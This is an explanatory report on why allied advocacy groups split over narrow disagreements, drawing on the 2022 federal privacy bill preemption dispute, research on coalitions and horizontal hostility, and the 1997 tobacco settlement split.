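# Why allied reform groups split over small differences in technology regulation

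## What is a narrow disagreement, and what does it mean for a coalition to split?

Many organisations usually back a law that restricts an industry or a technology, and they do not always agree. In tobacco control, climate policy, data privacy and nuclear disarmament, groups that wanted nearly the same rules have fought over one part of a deal. Sometimes the law they all wanted then failed or passed in a weaker form.

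In a recent example, American privacy groups split over the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have been the country's first comprehensive federal privacy law. A committee of the House of Representatives voted 53 to 2 for the bill in July 2022. A month later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 47 other civil rights, privacy and consumer groups asked the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, for a vote of the full House (EPIC, *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, 2022). The Electronic Frontier Foundation also wanted a federal privacy law, but objected that this one would override state laws and stop states from passing better ones. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the campaign behind California's own law, found "much to like" in the bill but argued against it for the same reason. Pelosi sided with California, as the Los Angeles Times reported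 in *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022). Four years later there is still no such law, and the experts who spoke to Quinlan (2026), for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, did not expect one that year.

In this report, a *camp* is a set of organisations, such as privacy advocates in the United States, that seek broadly the same regulation and see each other as allies. A *coalition* is a set of organisations, from one camp or several, that act together on a stated goal while remaining separate. The 48 signatories were a coalition, though only for one letter. A *joint proposal* is a single bill, ballot measure or treaty text that its sponsors ask several allied groups to back. Allied groups *split* when they take opposite public positions on the same proposal or back rival proposals.

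That last definition leaves out a lot. Two days before the committee voted, the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to the committee's leaders (ACLU, 2022), praising much of the bill and asking them to delete or substantially amend the parts that overrode state law. It made no recommendation on the vote. This is not a split, and neither is a group's decision to sign nothing and return no calls. Silence can hurt a bill as much as open opposition, but outsiders can rarely date or count it, so the definition covers only what groups did in public. A coalition splits only when members that had been acting together end up on opposite sides, so a camp can split without any coalition splitting. EFF, for example, did not sign the letter of the 48, so it had nothing to leave.

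### The legal terms

Federal law in the United States can override state law, and lawyers call this *preemption*. How much it overrides depends largely on what Congress writes. A *floor* sets a minimum and lets states go further. The standard example, which Duke University uses in *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022), is HIPAA, the health privacy law. It protects patients in every state, and EFF pointed out that New York, Texas, Washington and Louisiana have added stronger rules. A *ceiling* prevents states from going further. Duke's example is the federal cigarette labelling law, which bars states from requiring their own health warnings on packets.

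A regulatory floor guards against lax rules, and a ceiling guards against strict ones. In *Asymmetrical Regulation*, the law professor William Buzbee (2007) argued that the two differ fundamentally in what they do to institutions, though they look like mirror images. A floor lets states, towns and courts keep adding to the rules, so a company may face several lawmakers at once and overlapping obligations. A ceiling prevents these additions. Ceilings have also been far less common, according to Buzbee (2009).

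*Legal immunity* protects a company from lawsuits, or from losing them, where somebody would otherwise have a claim. In 2005 Congress gave gun makers a form of it by limiting their liability when others misuse their products. Mexico sued several gun makers in 2021 over the flow of guns to its drug cartels (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Mexico’s Gun Lawsuit*). In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the 2005 law barred the suit, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided dealers' unlawful sales (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). Legal immunity and ceiling preemption are both *lock-in clauses*, terms that make it harder to strengthen the law later.

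A *private right of action* lets individuals, not only officials, sue over violations of a law. Illinois and Texas both restrict how companies collect biometric data such as fingerprints. In Illinois, a person whose data a company took unlawfully can sue for damages. In Texas, only the state attorney general can sue, though the penalty can reach $25,000 per violation, according to MLex's *Texas biometric privacy law carries civil penalty of up to $25,000*. The law firm Winston & Strawn expected lawsuits in Texas to stay relatively rare because individuals can't bring them. Two laws with similar rules can therefore differ a lot in how often anyone enforces them.

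The last term, *revenue-neutral tax*, comes from climate policy. Such a tax raises no money overall because the government gives back what it collects, usually by cutting other taxes. For example, if a state collects $1 billion a year from a tax on carbon emissions and cuts its sales tax by $1 billion, its carbon tax is revenue-neutral and provides no new money for solar panels or bus routes.

### How narrow is narrow?

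A *narrow disagreement* is a dispute between allies whose ideal laws are much closer to each other than either is to existing law, no matter how heated the dispute gets. For example, if twenty provisions matter and existing law has two of them, a group that wants all twenty and an ally that wants nineteen are one provision apart, while each is seventeen or eighteen away from existing law.

The 2022 dispute seems at first to pass this test. EFF, the ACLU and the 48 groups all wanted a strong federal privacy law that individuals could sue under. The 48 groups did not present preemption as good in itself. They wrote that "some compromise is necessary" and described the bill's override of state law as limited. So the two sides' preferred texts may have been closer than their public positions.

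Counting provisions treats them all as equally important, though, and they are not. Consider Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Its central clause is 26 words long, according to FIRE, a free speech organisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) reports that courts have dismissed claims of defamation, negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking under it. The clause's effect has also changed through court rulings. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the law gives companies a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, called this "a huge deal" because the law's main value had been to get weak cases dismissed early. Two allies who disagreed only about that clause would score one point apart on the test, even though their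 positions would lead to very different internets.

Preemption has this property to an extreme degree, because it decides what happens to other laws. Californians for Consumer Privacy listed its objections to the federal bill under nineteen headings, including a weaker definition of personal data, no coverage of banks, and looser rules on location tracking. Most of these objections depended on the preemption clause, because they concerned places where California's law was stronger than the bill. If the bill had been a floor, California would have kept its stronger rules. A blogger at TeachPrivacy, a privacy training company outside the campaign, reacted similarly, grading the bill B+ but calling its preemption clause a "Faustian bargain".

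Another problem with "existing law" is that it differs from state to state. For people in a state with no general privacy statute, almost any version of the 2022 bill would have been a large improvement. Californians already had an agency with guaranteed funding and a law that the legislature could amend by simple majority only in ways that did not harm privacy. For them, the bill was close to existing law, and on some points worse.

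Allied groups even disagree about how far apart their positions are, and the people judging the gap are usually parties to the dispute. The 48 groups said California's law lacked the private right of action that the bill provided. Californians for Consumer Privacy replied, in effect, that California did have one, for data breaches, with damages of $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, and that the federal version was so weak that it existed "in name only". Supporters writing in Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* accepted that a bill that overrides state laws has to be stronger than those laws, and believed that this one was.

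The test still separates disputes among allies from disputes between, say, privacy groups and data brokers, which is its main purpose. It works better with a second question, which is whether the objectors would support the bill if only the disputed clause changed. Californians for Consumer Privacy seems likely to have done so, or come close to it, since it noted that the bill spared Illinois's biometric law and asked for the same exemption. EFF probably would not have, because it also objected that the bill removed telephone companies from the reach of an existing federal privacy rule and that its right to sue was full of exceptions. Neither problem concerned whether the bill should be a floor or a ceiling for state law. The same bill therefore produced one strictly narrow dispute and one somewhat wider dispute within the same camp in the same summer.

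### Blocking a bill and agreeing on one

The members of a coalition that wants to stop a bill need to agree only that it should not pass, even if their reasons conflict. EFF thought the 2022 bill's right to sue was too weak, while many companies wanted no such right at all, but both could have opposed the bill without resolving that disagreement. A coalition that has to agree on a text must resolve it. Members may then leave over any clause, and the last holdout has a lot of bargaining power.

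Sociologists have studied coalitions for decades, though mostly in protest movements and strikes rather than in the drafting of bills. Van Dyke and Amos (2017) reviewed this research in *Social movement coalitions* and found five factors that affect whether a coalition forms. One is social ties. The links and past collaborations of five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, the American coalition against the invasion of Iraq. Organisational structure also matters: groups that work on many issues, and have professional leaders and a division of labour, join more easily than groups that make every decision collectively. A third factor is the political environment, especially a shared threat. In Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women that had divided along class lines came together when anti-abortion campaigners tried to close local clinics.

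Groups with little money have more reason to pool it, but coalition work takes money and time, and on balance coalitions form more often when both are plentiful.

The findings on the remaining factor, ideology, bear most directly on narrow disagreements. Shared ideology generally helps coalitions, and sometimes it has been enough by itself. Yet Haydu's study of the late nineteenth-century campaign against adulterated food, which Van Dyke and Amos discuss, found three organisations working together with quite different views of the problem. Western farmers blamed eastern big business, temperance women thought impure food led to drink, and a consumers' league thought women had a duty to protect the household. Van Dyke and Amos's explanation is that loose, occasional alliances can tolerate large differences, while groups that meet constantly and plan jointly need closer agreement. A formal anti-war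 coalition in the Netherlands, for example, had trouble mobilising people because its members fought over strategy and framing.

Negotiating a bill clause by clause is the second sort of work. If the pattern carries over, allies who have cooperated happily for years on petitions and hearings could find that they agree less than they thought when they first have to write a text together. ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025), a literature review for an American foundation, is consistent with this. It concluded that coalition members usually share values but differ over tools, and one study it summarises found that like-minded groups were drawn together mainly by avoiding a common opponent. (Its compilers found articles with AI search tools and checked the machine summaries against the originals, so the review is more a guide to the research than an assessment of it.)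 These findings make it reasonable to infer that coalitions hold together better when blocking legislation than when drafting it, but neither review tested this.

Once a coalition exists, it lasts partly because of the same five things and partly because its members develop trust in each other and commitment to the coalition itself. It can end when the threat it formed against goes away. An American anti-war coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, since many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the problem. An alliance of unions and environmentalists in Wisconsin collapsed after ten years because of shrinking resources, ideological differences and poor communication. A difference that allies once tolerated can also become unacceptable without anyone changing position. Feminists for Life had campaigned alongside the National Organization for Women for the Equal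 Rights Amendment, but after *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central question for feminists, the group's opposition to abortion made it increasingly hard to find partners.

### Four fields, and what they cannot show

Tobacco control, climate policy, privacy law and nuclear arms control are worth comparing because in each, allies faced a concrete proposal in public and had to take a side, and because the disputed term varied. It was legal immunity for tobacco in 1997, revenue neutrality for Washington State's carbon tax, and mostly preemption for privacy. The nuclear allies instead had a *frame dispute*, an argument within a movement over what the problem is, what to do about it, or how to present it. If a movement can split when no lock-in clause has been proposed, such clauses cannot be the whole explanation for splits.

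Ruling something out in this way is about the strongest conclusion these cases allow. They were all chosen because the allies split, so they can't show how likely a split is. Even if nine out of ten of these splits involved a lock-in clause, the clause would explain nothing if nine out of ten bills that allies backed without dispute also had one. Nobody has counted how many of those bills had one.

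The second group is also hard to find, because groups that settle their differences over the phone leave little record. The letter of the 48 is an unusually full record of an agreement and names every signatory, but it doesn't show which of them had wanted a floor and given way, or what persuaded them. The scholarly literature does not fill the gap. Van Dyke and Amos found "surprisingly few studies" of how coalitions affect a movement's success, and little on right-wing coalitions, so even the general findings draw mostly on one side of politics.

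Participants also wrote much of the history. They know things that no outsider does, but they had taken a side, often in print, before they explained what happened. The winners of an argument tend to remember it as a matter of principle, and the losers as a missed chance. A fact is probably reliable when two opponents' accounts agree on it, but their accounts of each other's motives deserve much less trust.

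## Why would groups that want nearly the same thing reject the same deal?

Two groups with identical goals can reach opposite decisions about the same bill simply because one is more hopeful about getting a better bill later. When allies split, however, each side tends to attribute the other's decision to its character. Groups that accepted the deal call the others purists, and groups that refused it call the others sell-outs.

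### A model of accepting and refusing

Suppose every group in a camp values existing law at 0, the bill on offer at 60, and a stronger bill that might pass later at 90, in arbitrary units. Let *p* be the chance of winning the stronger bill later and *f* the chance that accepting the bill on offer rules the stronger one out. A lock-in clause such as ceiling preemption raises *f*, while a plain floor leaves it near 0.

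A group that refuses the deal gets 90 if the stronger bill passes and nothing if it doesn't, so refusing is worth 90*p* on average. A group that accepts gets 60 for certain, plus another 30 if the stronger bill was winnable and the deal did not rule it out, so accepting is worth 60 + 30*p*(1 − *f*) on average.

Accepting the deal is worth 60(1 − *p*) − 30*pf* more to the group than refusing it. By accepting, the group gains 60 if the stronger bill would never have passed, and loses 30 if the bill would have passed but the deal blocked it. Accepting is better when *p* is below 60/(60 + 30*f*).

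If *f* is 0, that threshold is 1, so every group that isn't certain of getting the stronger bill should accept. Even a group that puts its chances at 95% does slightly better by accepting (88.5 against 85.5), since it can take the 60 and keep campaigning. The threshold falls as *f* rises. The table shows the results for a doubtful group, which puts *p* at 0.6, and a hopeful one, which puts it at 0.75.

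| Chance that accepting rules out the stronger bill (*f*) | Accept if *p* is below | Doubtful group (*p* = 0.6): accept / refuse | Hopeful group (*p* = 0.75): accept / refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 78 / 54 | 82.5 / 67.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 69 / 54 | 71.25 / 67.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 60 / 54 | 60 / 67.5 |

The two groups split only in the bottom row. They disagreed about *p* all along, but this didn't affect their decisions until the deal included a strong lock-in clause. The hopeful group rejects the deal only when *f* exceeds two-thirds, so a weak clause would not lose its support. The drafters could therefore regain that support without changing the group's forecast, for example by letting the preemption clause expire after some years, if that lowered *f* enough.

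Existing law is worth more to some groups than to others, as the Californian objections to the 2022 privacy bill showed. Suppose a state's own law is already worth 50 to a group there. If the group refuses the deal, it still has at least 50, so under a complete lock-in the threshold for refusing drops from 0.67 to 0.25. At *p* = 0.6, this group gets 60 by accepting and an expected 74 by refusing, while a group in a state with no such law gets 60 by accepting and an expected 54 by refusing. The two groups therefore split even though they have the same goals and the same estimate of *p*.

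If forecasts and lock-in clauses cause splits, the groups that reject a deal should be those most hopeful about a later bill or those with the most to lose from the present one. They should rejoin their allies once the clause is removed. Whether they like those allies should not affect their decision.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that accepting a partial win changes the odds of a fuller one only by ruling it out, but partial wins also change the movement. The sociologist Kretschmer points out in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* that after a major victory, people who cared only about that issue leave, and those who remain have to agree on what comes next. Her examples of movements that lost energy because they won are the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights. In the model, a loss of energy has the same effect as a lock-in clause. If accepting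 would halve the movement's chances of passing the stronger bill, *f* is 0.5, even if nothing in the text of the bill prevents a stronger one. A group that expects supporters to drift away can therefore reasonably refuse a bill even when the group's lawyers see no harm in it. If a partial win would instead bring in recruits and allies in office, *f* is in effect negative and the case for accepting gets stronger.

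Delay matters too, because a tobacco or climate law that passes five years late doesn't help the people harmed in the meantime. If the groups count benefits over twenty years and the stronger bill would take five years to win, its value falls from 90 to 67.5. Under a complete lock-in, the threshold then rises from 0.67 to 0.89, and both the hopeful and the doubtful group accept the deal. A wait of a little over two years is enough to change the hopeful group's decision. Allies who agree on everything else may therefore split over how urgent the harm is.

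Both *p* and *f* are guesses, and the groups don't trust each other's. If they did, they would pool what they knew, and their estimates would move closer together. But people who have spent a year negotiating a deal have a motive to believe that nothing better is coming, while people whose supporters admire boldness have a motive to believe that something better is. Events rarely show whose guess was right, because once a camp has accepted or refused a deal, nobody sees what the other choice would have brought.

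The model also assumes that each group's answer alone decides the outcome. In practice, a legislator can cite the groups that accepted as proof that the bill is good enough, which lowers *p* for the groups that refused. Refusing can also be a bargaining move. A group that expects a better offer next week may reject a deal it would take if it thought the offer was final.

### Hostility between similar groups

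Sigmund Freud used the term "narcissism of minor differences" for the way neighbouring and closely related peoples, such as the English and the Scots, feud with and ridicule each other. The idea took on its full meaning only in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), according to the encyclopaedia entry *Narcissism of Minor Differences*. Freud's explanation, which involves no calculation, was that aggression towards neighbours made it easier for each people to hold together. He admitted that the name "does not do much to explain it".

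The feminist Florynce Kennedy coined the term "horizontal hostility" for fights among members of minority groups, according to *Infighting and Insurrection*, Ghaziani and Kretschmer's 2019 review of research on conflict inside movements. The social psychologists Judith White and Ellen Langer later tested a more specific version, using the term to mean a minority group's relatively unfavourable view of a similar group that is closer to the mainstream. White said in *Minority Wannabes*, a Harvard Magazine article, that the hostility is "always in that direction and never the other".

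In one study, White and Langer showed a portfolio of nature photographs to 283 people at a rock concert and a gay pride rally, and varied the artist's gender and sexual orientation in the biography. Bisexual judges gave the photographs an average of 5.9 out of 9 when the artist was gay or lesbian and 4.6 when the artist was heterosexual. Gay and lesbian judges also gave a gay or lesbian artist 5.9, but they rated a bisexual artist, whose orientation was closer to their own, only slightly higher than a heterosexual one (5.2 versus 5.0).

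White, Schmitt and Langer (2006), in *Horizontal Hostility*, then asked what makes the effect stronger or weaker. They found the same pattern among members of minority political parties in Greece. In another study, 76 vegetarians and 37 vegans rated each other, and the researchers reminded some of them of meat-eaters. The reminder led vegans to rate vegetarians lower and vegetarians to rate vegans higher. Students at Dartmouth College likewise became cooler towards a similar but more mainstream college when the researchers drew their attention to the mainstream. They became warmer when reminded of a minority identity that the two colleges shared. White and colleagues concluded that people want to keep their own group distinct. Outsiders are likely to confuse it with a similar, milder group, so the milder group threatens it more than an openly different one does.

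A larger test, with 431 people who did not eat meat, only partly supported the theory. *Horizontal Hostility among Non-Meat Eaters* (Rothgerber, 2014) separated people who avoided meat for ethical reasons from those who did so mainly for their health. It ranked the groups by distance from meat-eaters, with health vegetarians nearest, then ethical vegetarians, then vegans. Ethical vegetarians responded as the theory predicted. Those who had first rated meat-eaters gave health vegetarians 4.38 on a seven-point scale and vegans 5.37, while those who had not rated meat-eaters gave the two groups nearly equal scores.

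Among vegans who had not rated meat-eaters first, those with ethical motives rated ethical vegetarians higher than health vegetarians (5.63 against 4.89). This contradicted the prediction that vegans would be coolest towards ethical vegetarians, the group most like them. Rothgerber concluded that people cared more about why others avoided meat than about exactly what they ate. He recruited mostly through a vegetarian organisation, so his respondents were probably more committed than most.

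In *Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation* (2004), Jetten, Spears and Postmes pooled 60 tests of whether similarity between groups affects how sharply they set themselves apart. It had no significant effect overall, but similar groups set themselves apart more when researchers measured behaviour, while clearly different groups did so more when they measured judgements. Similarity also led people who identified strongly with their group to set it apart more, and people who identified weakly to set it apart less.

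The theory did best when people identified strongly with their group and when studies measured behaviour. Both conditions probably hold for reform groups, since their staff are likely to identify strongly with them and opposing a bill is behaviour. But the experiments by White and Rothgerber are awkward to apply to these groups, because they mostly collected ratings, which are judgements, and none offered anyone a joint proposal to accept or reject. "Hostility" is also rather strong for what they measured, since even the 4.38 that Rothgerber's ethical vegetarians gave was above the middle of the scale.

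Still, if identity drives splits, the more radical group should be more hostile to the more moderate group than the moderate group is to it. Hostility should grow when outsiders are watching, because they might mistake one group for the other, and shrink when something reminds both groups of what they share. It should also continue after drafters resolve the objection to the clause, because a group defending its distinctness would find a new objection, whereas a group reasoning as in the model would have no reason to.

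A group's wish to be distinct is hard to separate from ordinary rivalry over money or recognition. White and Langer found that varsity soccer players directed their hostility at the junior varsity, who might take their playing time, rather than at recreational players, who could not. Rothgerber's study is useful partly because its subjects, vegans and vegetarians, have few resources to fight over.

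### How groups make decisions

The sociologist William Gamson compared 53 protest groups and found that those with a clear, centralised hierarchy were best at avoiding schisms, or formal breaks. Groups that spread authority widely were much more likely to break up. Students for a Democratic Society, the American student organisation of the 1960s, encouraged members to take part in its decisions, which worked badly once it had grown large. The Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power, disintegrated after similar trouble. Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out that Gamson counted only formal schisms as conflict, so we can learn little from his figures about groups that quarrelled bitterly but stayed together.

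How much an organisation demands of its members also affects whether it splits. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that organisations with a long trial period for new members, strict principles and little tolerance for outside interests tend to split into factions. They thought a split was less likely in organisations that ask for little and let members belong to other groups.

Deborah Balser compared Students for a Democratic Society with a civil rights group, a union federation and the environmental group Earth First!. She found that schism depended on external factors as well as internal ones, including repression, resources, relations with other organisations and the chances of political success. A loose organisation copes well with dissent in calm conditions. But as political openings closed for Students for a Democratic Society, one wing became more willing to use violence, another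 argued that violence would turn the public away, and members could no longer avoid choosing between them. A joint proposal with a date for a vote may force a similar choice on allied reform groups, though Balser did not study that.

Movements also often split when they are doing well. Kretschmer argues that people have less reason to settle their differences when money and recruits are plentiful, because a breakaway group can support itself. Van Dyke and Amos found that plentiful resources also help coalitions form, so a boom may produce more alliances and more breakups at once. Breakups in a boom attract little attention because both groups survive, whereas in decline observers look for somebody to blame. Diarmuid Maguire found that members of the British anti-nuclear movement had disagreed about policy and strategy from the beginning, but their disagreements became much more visible when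 the movement shrank.

Nearly all of this research concerns people leaving a single organisation, which is different from allied organisations splitting over a bill. The most plausible link is how groups make decisions. Some small groups act only by consensus, so one determined member can keep the group from signing, while a director who can decide alone can sign the same afternoon. If structure matters most, the same loosely run groups should repeatedly fail to back bills, whether or not the bills contain lock-in clauses, and splits should become more frequent after rapid growth, when new members do not yet know or trust the old ones.

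### Being left out of the talks

A group may also reject a deal because others negotiated it without them, though the evidence for this is less direct. The psychologist Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% called it favourable or even-handed towards the United States, compared with 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Psychologists use the term *reactive devaluation* for thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it.

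The result is about opponents, so it doesn't apply directly to allies. But if a few groups negotiate with an industry in private, the other groups first see the text as something the industry has already agreed to, much as some of the pedestrians saw a plan from Gorbachev.

Their suspicion may be reasonable. A company usually signs terms it can accept, so its signature is evidence about those terms, and outsiders do not know what the company gave up in return. The negotiators may also have heard a committee chair explain in detail why a stronger bill lacks the votes, and so leave with a lower *p*, while the excluded groups have only the negotiators' word for it. Exclusion can thus produce the difference in forecasts that splits the two groups in the model.

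If exclusion itself leads groups to reject a deal, the split should fall between groups that were invited to the talks and those that weren't, with uninvited moderate groups objecting alongside radical ones. Their first complaints should be about how the deal was made. The same text should also be better received when the drafters consult everyone before announcing it.

This kind of evidence is easy to misread, though, because negotiators tend to leave out groups they expect to be difficult. Those groups would then refuse more often than invited ones even if exclusion had no effect on them. A group that took part throughout and still refused is more informative, since exclusion cannot explain its refusal.

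### When the stakes are real

The people who call a difference minor often want the deal, and calling an objection petty lets them argue against it without answering it.

The National Organization for Women had two early splits over major issues. Conservative members from Ohio walked out of a conference over the decision to support abortion rights and later formed the Women's Equity Action League. Other members left when the organisation endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written women's equality into the Constitution. The amendment would also have voided labour protections for working women that American unions had long fought for, and many members with union ties sided with their unions. In the model's terms, the members who left might have valued the amendment less than existing law because it would have removed those protections.

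A dispute about a name can have practical consequences. Lesbian and gay activists planning marches on Washington fought at length over whether to name bisexual and transgender people in the title. Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out that the choice affected fundraising, the march's demands and the selection of speakers. The title may also have mattered to people's sense of who belonged, which makes the dispute look like horizontal hostility. Both explanations fit, and the length of the argument isn't evidence for one over the other.

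A more useful test is whether the objectors return once the disputed term is gone. If they do, the term was probably the reason they objected. If they stay away, identity becomes a more plausible explanation, but they may also have other substantive objections, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did to the 2022 privacy bill.

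## Why did tobacco control advocates divide over the 1997 settlement?

In June 1997 five American tobacco companies agreed to pay $368.5 billion and submit to federal regulation if Congress limited the lawsuits against them. Tobacco control advocates had wanted most of that regulation for years. Some endorsed the agreement and others campaigned against it. The bill that grew out of it died in the Senate a year later. The companies then settled with the states on narrower terms, and federal regulation took another eleven years.

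### The lawsuits and the secret talks

American smokers had been suing cigarette makers since the 1950s without success. By the early 1990s they had filed 813 claims, of which 23 had gone to trial. The companies lost two of those trials and won both on appeal, according to a June 1998 essay in The New York Review of Books. Juries tended to think that smokers knew the risks. In 1994 Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, avoided this problem by suing on behalf of the state, which could not be blamed for choosing to smoke but had paid to treat sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people. Private lawyers financed such suits for a share of the winnings, so attorneys general did not have to ask their legislatures for money. By the end of May 1997, 31 states had followed Mississippi, according to *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco* (Derthick,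 2001).

Individual lawsuits were also becoming dangerous for the tobacco companies. In August 1996 a Florida jury ordered Brown & Williamson to pay $750,000 to a man with lung cancer, partly because jurors saw documents that a paralegal had secretly copied at the company's law firm. The next day Philip Morris, a different company, lost $12 billion in market value. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, which together controlled three-quarters of the cigarette market, were already negotiating in secret with Dick Scruggs, the lawyer running Moore's case. That summer they had offered $150 billion in return for fifteen years of full immunity and an exemption from any regulation of nicotine by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

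Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had worked for tobacco control laws for more than 35 years. He began to consider a deal in April 1996, when the historian Richard Kluger proposed one in the New York Times Magazine. Kluger's plan would have given the companies blanket immunity from smokers' lawsuits in return for FDA regulation, larger warnings and a doubling of the federal cigarette tax to 48 cents a pack. Pertschuk recalls in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that he found the immunity galling but the idea intriguing. Thirty years of lawsuits had not paid victims a cent, and no jury had yet heard the states' new legal theories. Congress had almost never passed a tobacco law that the industry did not want. If the companies wanted a law, their lobbyists would have to persuade friendly members of Congress to vote for regulation.

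Matthew Myers joined settlement talks with the tobacco industry in 1997, although colleagues had pleaded with him to stay out. According to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, public health groups had agreed in October 1996 not to make a deal with the industry. On 3 April 1997, Myers met the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds at a hotel in Virginia, along with trial lawyers and state attorneys general. He was general counsel of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, a young organisation that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation largely financed. In 1984 he had led the lobbying for stronger cigarette warnings, one of the few times that advocates had beaten the industry in Congress.

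### What the companies offered and what they wanted

The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997) of the agreement contains concessions that would have seemed unrealistic a few years earlier. The companies would pay $10 billion at once and make further payments over 25 years. They would give up billboards and stop using cartoons and human figures in advertisements, ending the use of Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man. They would pay penalties of up to $2 billion a year if under-age smoking did not fall by 30% in five years, 50% in seven and 60% in ten. The FDA would have explicit authority over tobacco.

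In return, Congress would end the states' lawsuits and all class actions, in which many plaintiffs sue together. Smokers could still sue individually, but they could not win punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, for anything the companies had done before the law took effect. The agreement also limited the industry's total payout in these cases each year to a third of its yearly payment, or about $5 billion once that payment reached its full $15 billion. Plaintiffs would have to wait for anything above the limit. The companies could also deduct 80 cents of every dollar they paid to plaintiffs from what they owed under the agreement, so a $100 million verdict would have cost them an extra $20 million.

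Supporters said that victims kept their right to sue. Critics answered that the right would be worth little, because suing a tobacco company cost far more than one smoker was likely to win in compensation, and few lawyers would take a case without the prospect of a class action or punitive damages. At least one investment analyst agreed, calling the result "virtual immunity", according to Weissman's 1997 article *The Great Tobacco Bailout* in Multinational Monitor. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, a leading opponent of the deal, had founded the magazine.

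The agreement would also have restricted the FDA's power over nicotine. For at least twelve years, the agency could order companies to reduce nicotine but not to eliminate it. It would have to justify each order in a formal, trial-like proceeding and show that the change would not create a large black market. That April, a federal judge in North Carolina had upheld the agency's authority over cigarettes without these conditions, though he struck down its advertising rules. Nearly every health group wanted these limits changed, including the American Cancer Society, which otherwise leaned towards a settlement, and the American Medical Association, whose past president had joined the talks.

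Tobacco control advocates divided over the settlement's clause on lawsuits. State powers were less of a problem than in the privacy dispute. States and towns could still have passed stricter smoking bans, stricter sales rules and higher taxes, though Glantz later said that the settlement would have meant "preemption of a lot of state and local activities". Existing federal limits on state rules about warnings and advertising would have continued.

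### Who refused, and why

Many groups rejected the deal before they knew its terms. In May 1997 the American Lung Association resolved to oppose any settlement that went beyond the states' Medicaid claims. Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, warned against "dealing with the devil". Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, whose members had won smoking bans town by town, denounced the talks, as did dozens of smaller groups. These groups thought that nobody from public health should take part in the talks, so being left out may explain some of their anger but not their opposition to the deal.

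C. Everett Koop, the former surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had led the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes, wanted a strong national law and thought the settlement was too weak. They chaired a committee of health groups that published its own blueprint for tobacco policy, and Kessler told a Senate committee that the deal would give away powers the FDA had just won in court. Glantz and his allies doubted that Washington would ever pass a good law. In a 1998 interview with Multinational Monitor, *What's Good for Tobacco is Bad for Public Health*, Glantz said that people like him did not see national legislation "as a big deal". In his experience, activists could usually raise enough money to win in a town, but in Congress they faced companies with unlimited money.

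Supporters and opponents also made different forecasts. Supporters kept repeating that 3,000 American children became addicted every day, so more would become addicted while advocates waited for a better law. Opponents thought a better offer was coming, and they had some evidence. Between the summer of 1996 and June 1997, the industry's offer had risen from $150 billion to $368.5 billion, and its demand had shrunk from full immunity to limits on lawsuits. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, noted that a lawyer for other states had said it was foolish not to have settled six months earlier. A settlement then would have come before the ruling in North Carolina and before Liggett, a small cigarette maker, made damaging admissions in its own settlement. Glantz told CorpWatch, in *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement*, that the industry was "really on the ropes right now".

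Opponents also valued the lawsuits because plaintiffs could force the companies to hand over internal files. Those files had exposed what the companies knew about nicotine and helped turn the public against them. Humphrey's office was fighting for documents that the companies called privileged or secret, some 500,000 in the Minnesota case alone. Nader warned that the deal would "effectively freeze tobacco control efforts for the foreseeable future". In the accept-or-refuse model, he was treating the lawsuit clause as a strong lock-in, even though states could still legislate, because it would have stopped the disclosures that were making legislation possible.

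Pertschuk and Glantz disagreed most deeply about whether a tobacco law needed the industry's consent. Pertschuk thought that Congress would not pass a strong law without it, so it might be worth trading the lawsuits for that consent. Glantz thought that anything the companies could "live with and prosper under" was bad for public health. He wanted to bypass Congress by having states settle one at a time, each asking for a little more than the last, while the FDA defended its existing rules in the Supreme Court. Mississippi's settlement in July 1997 helped this plan because it entitled the state to any better terms a later state won. When Florida got rid of its tobacco billboards, Mississippi's came down too.

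The argument became personal when activists from a group with ties to Nader picketed Tobacco-Free Kids. Their fliers showed Myers and his colleague Bill Novelli as "wanted" men and suggested that the organisation expected to make millions from administering the settlement. Myers and Tobacco-Free Kids pledged to refuse any such money. The more radical side's hostility to the more moderate one fits White and Langer's theory. But this account comes from Washington Monthly's admiring review of Pertschuk's book, and Pertschuk was defending Myers. Pertschuk got detailed accounts from most of the main participants, but not from Glantz.

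### The McCain bill

The agreement needed an act of Congress. On 1 October 1997 eleven health organisations, including Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association, formed a coalition called ENACT to press for one. At its launch the head of the Cancer Society listed ten elements that any law should contain, including full FDA authority, tough penalties, higher prices and no preemption of stricter state laws. The list omitted liability, which had divided advocates. Opponents joined a rival coalition, Save Lives, Not Tobacco.

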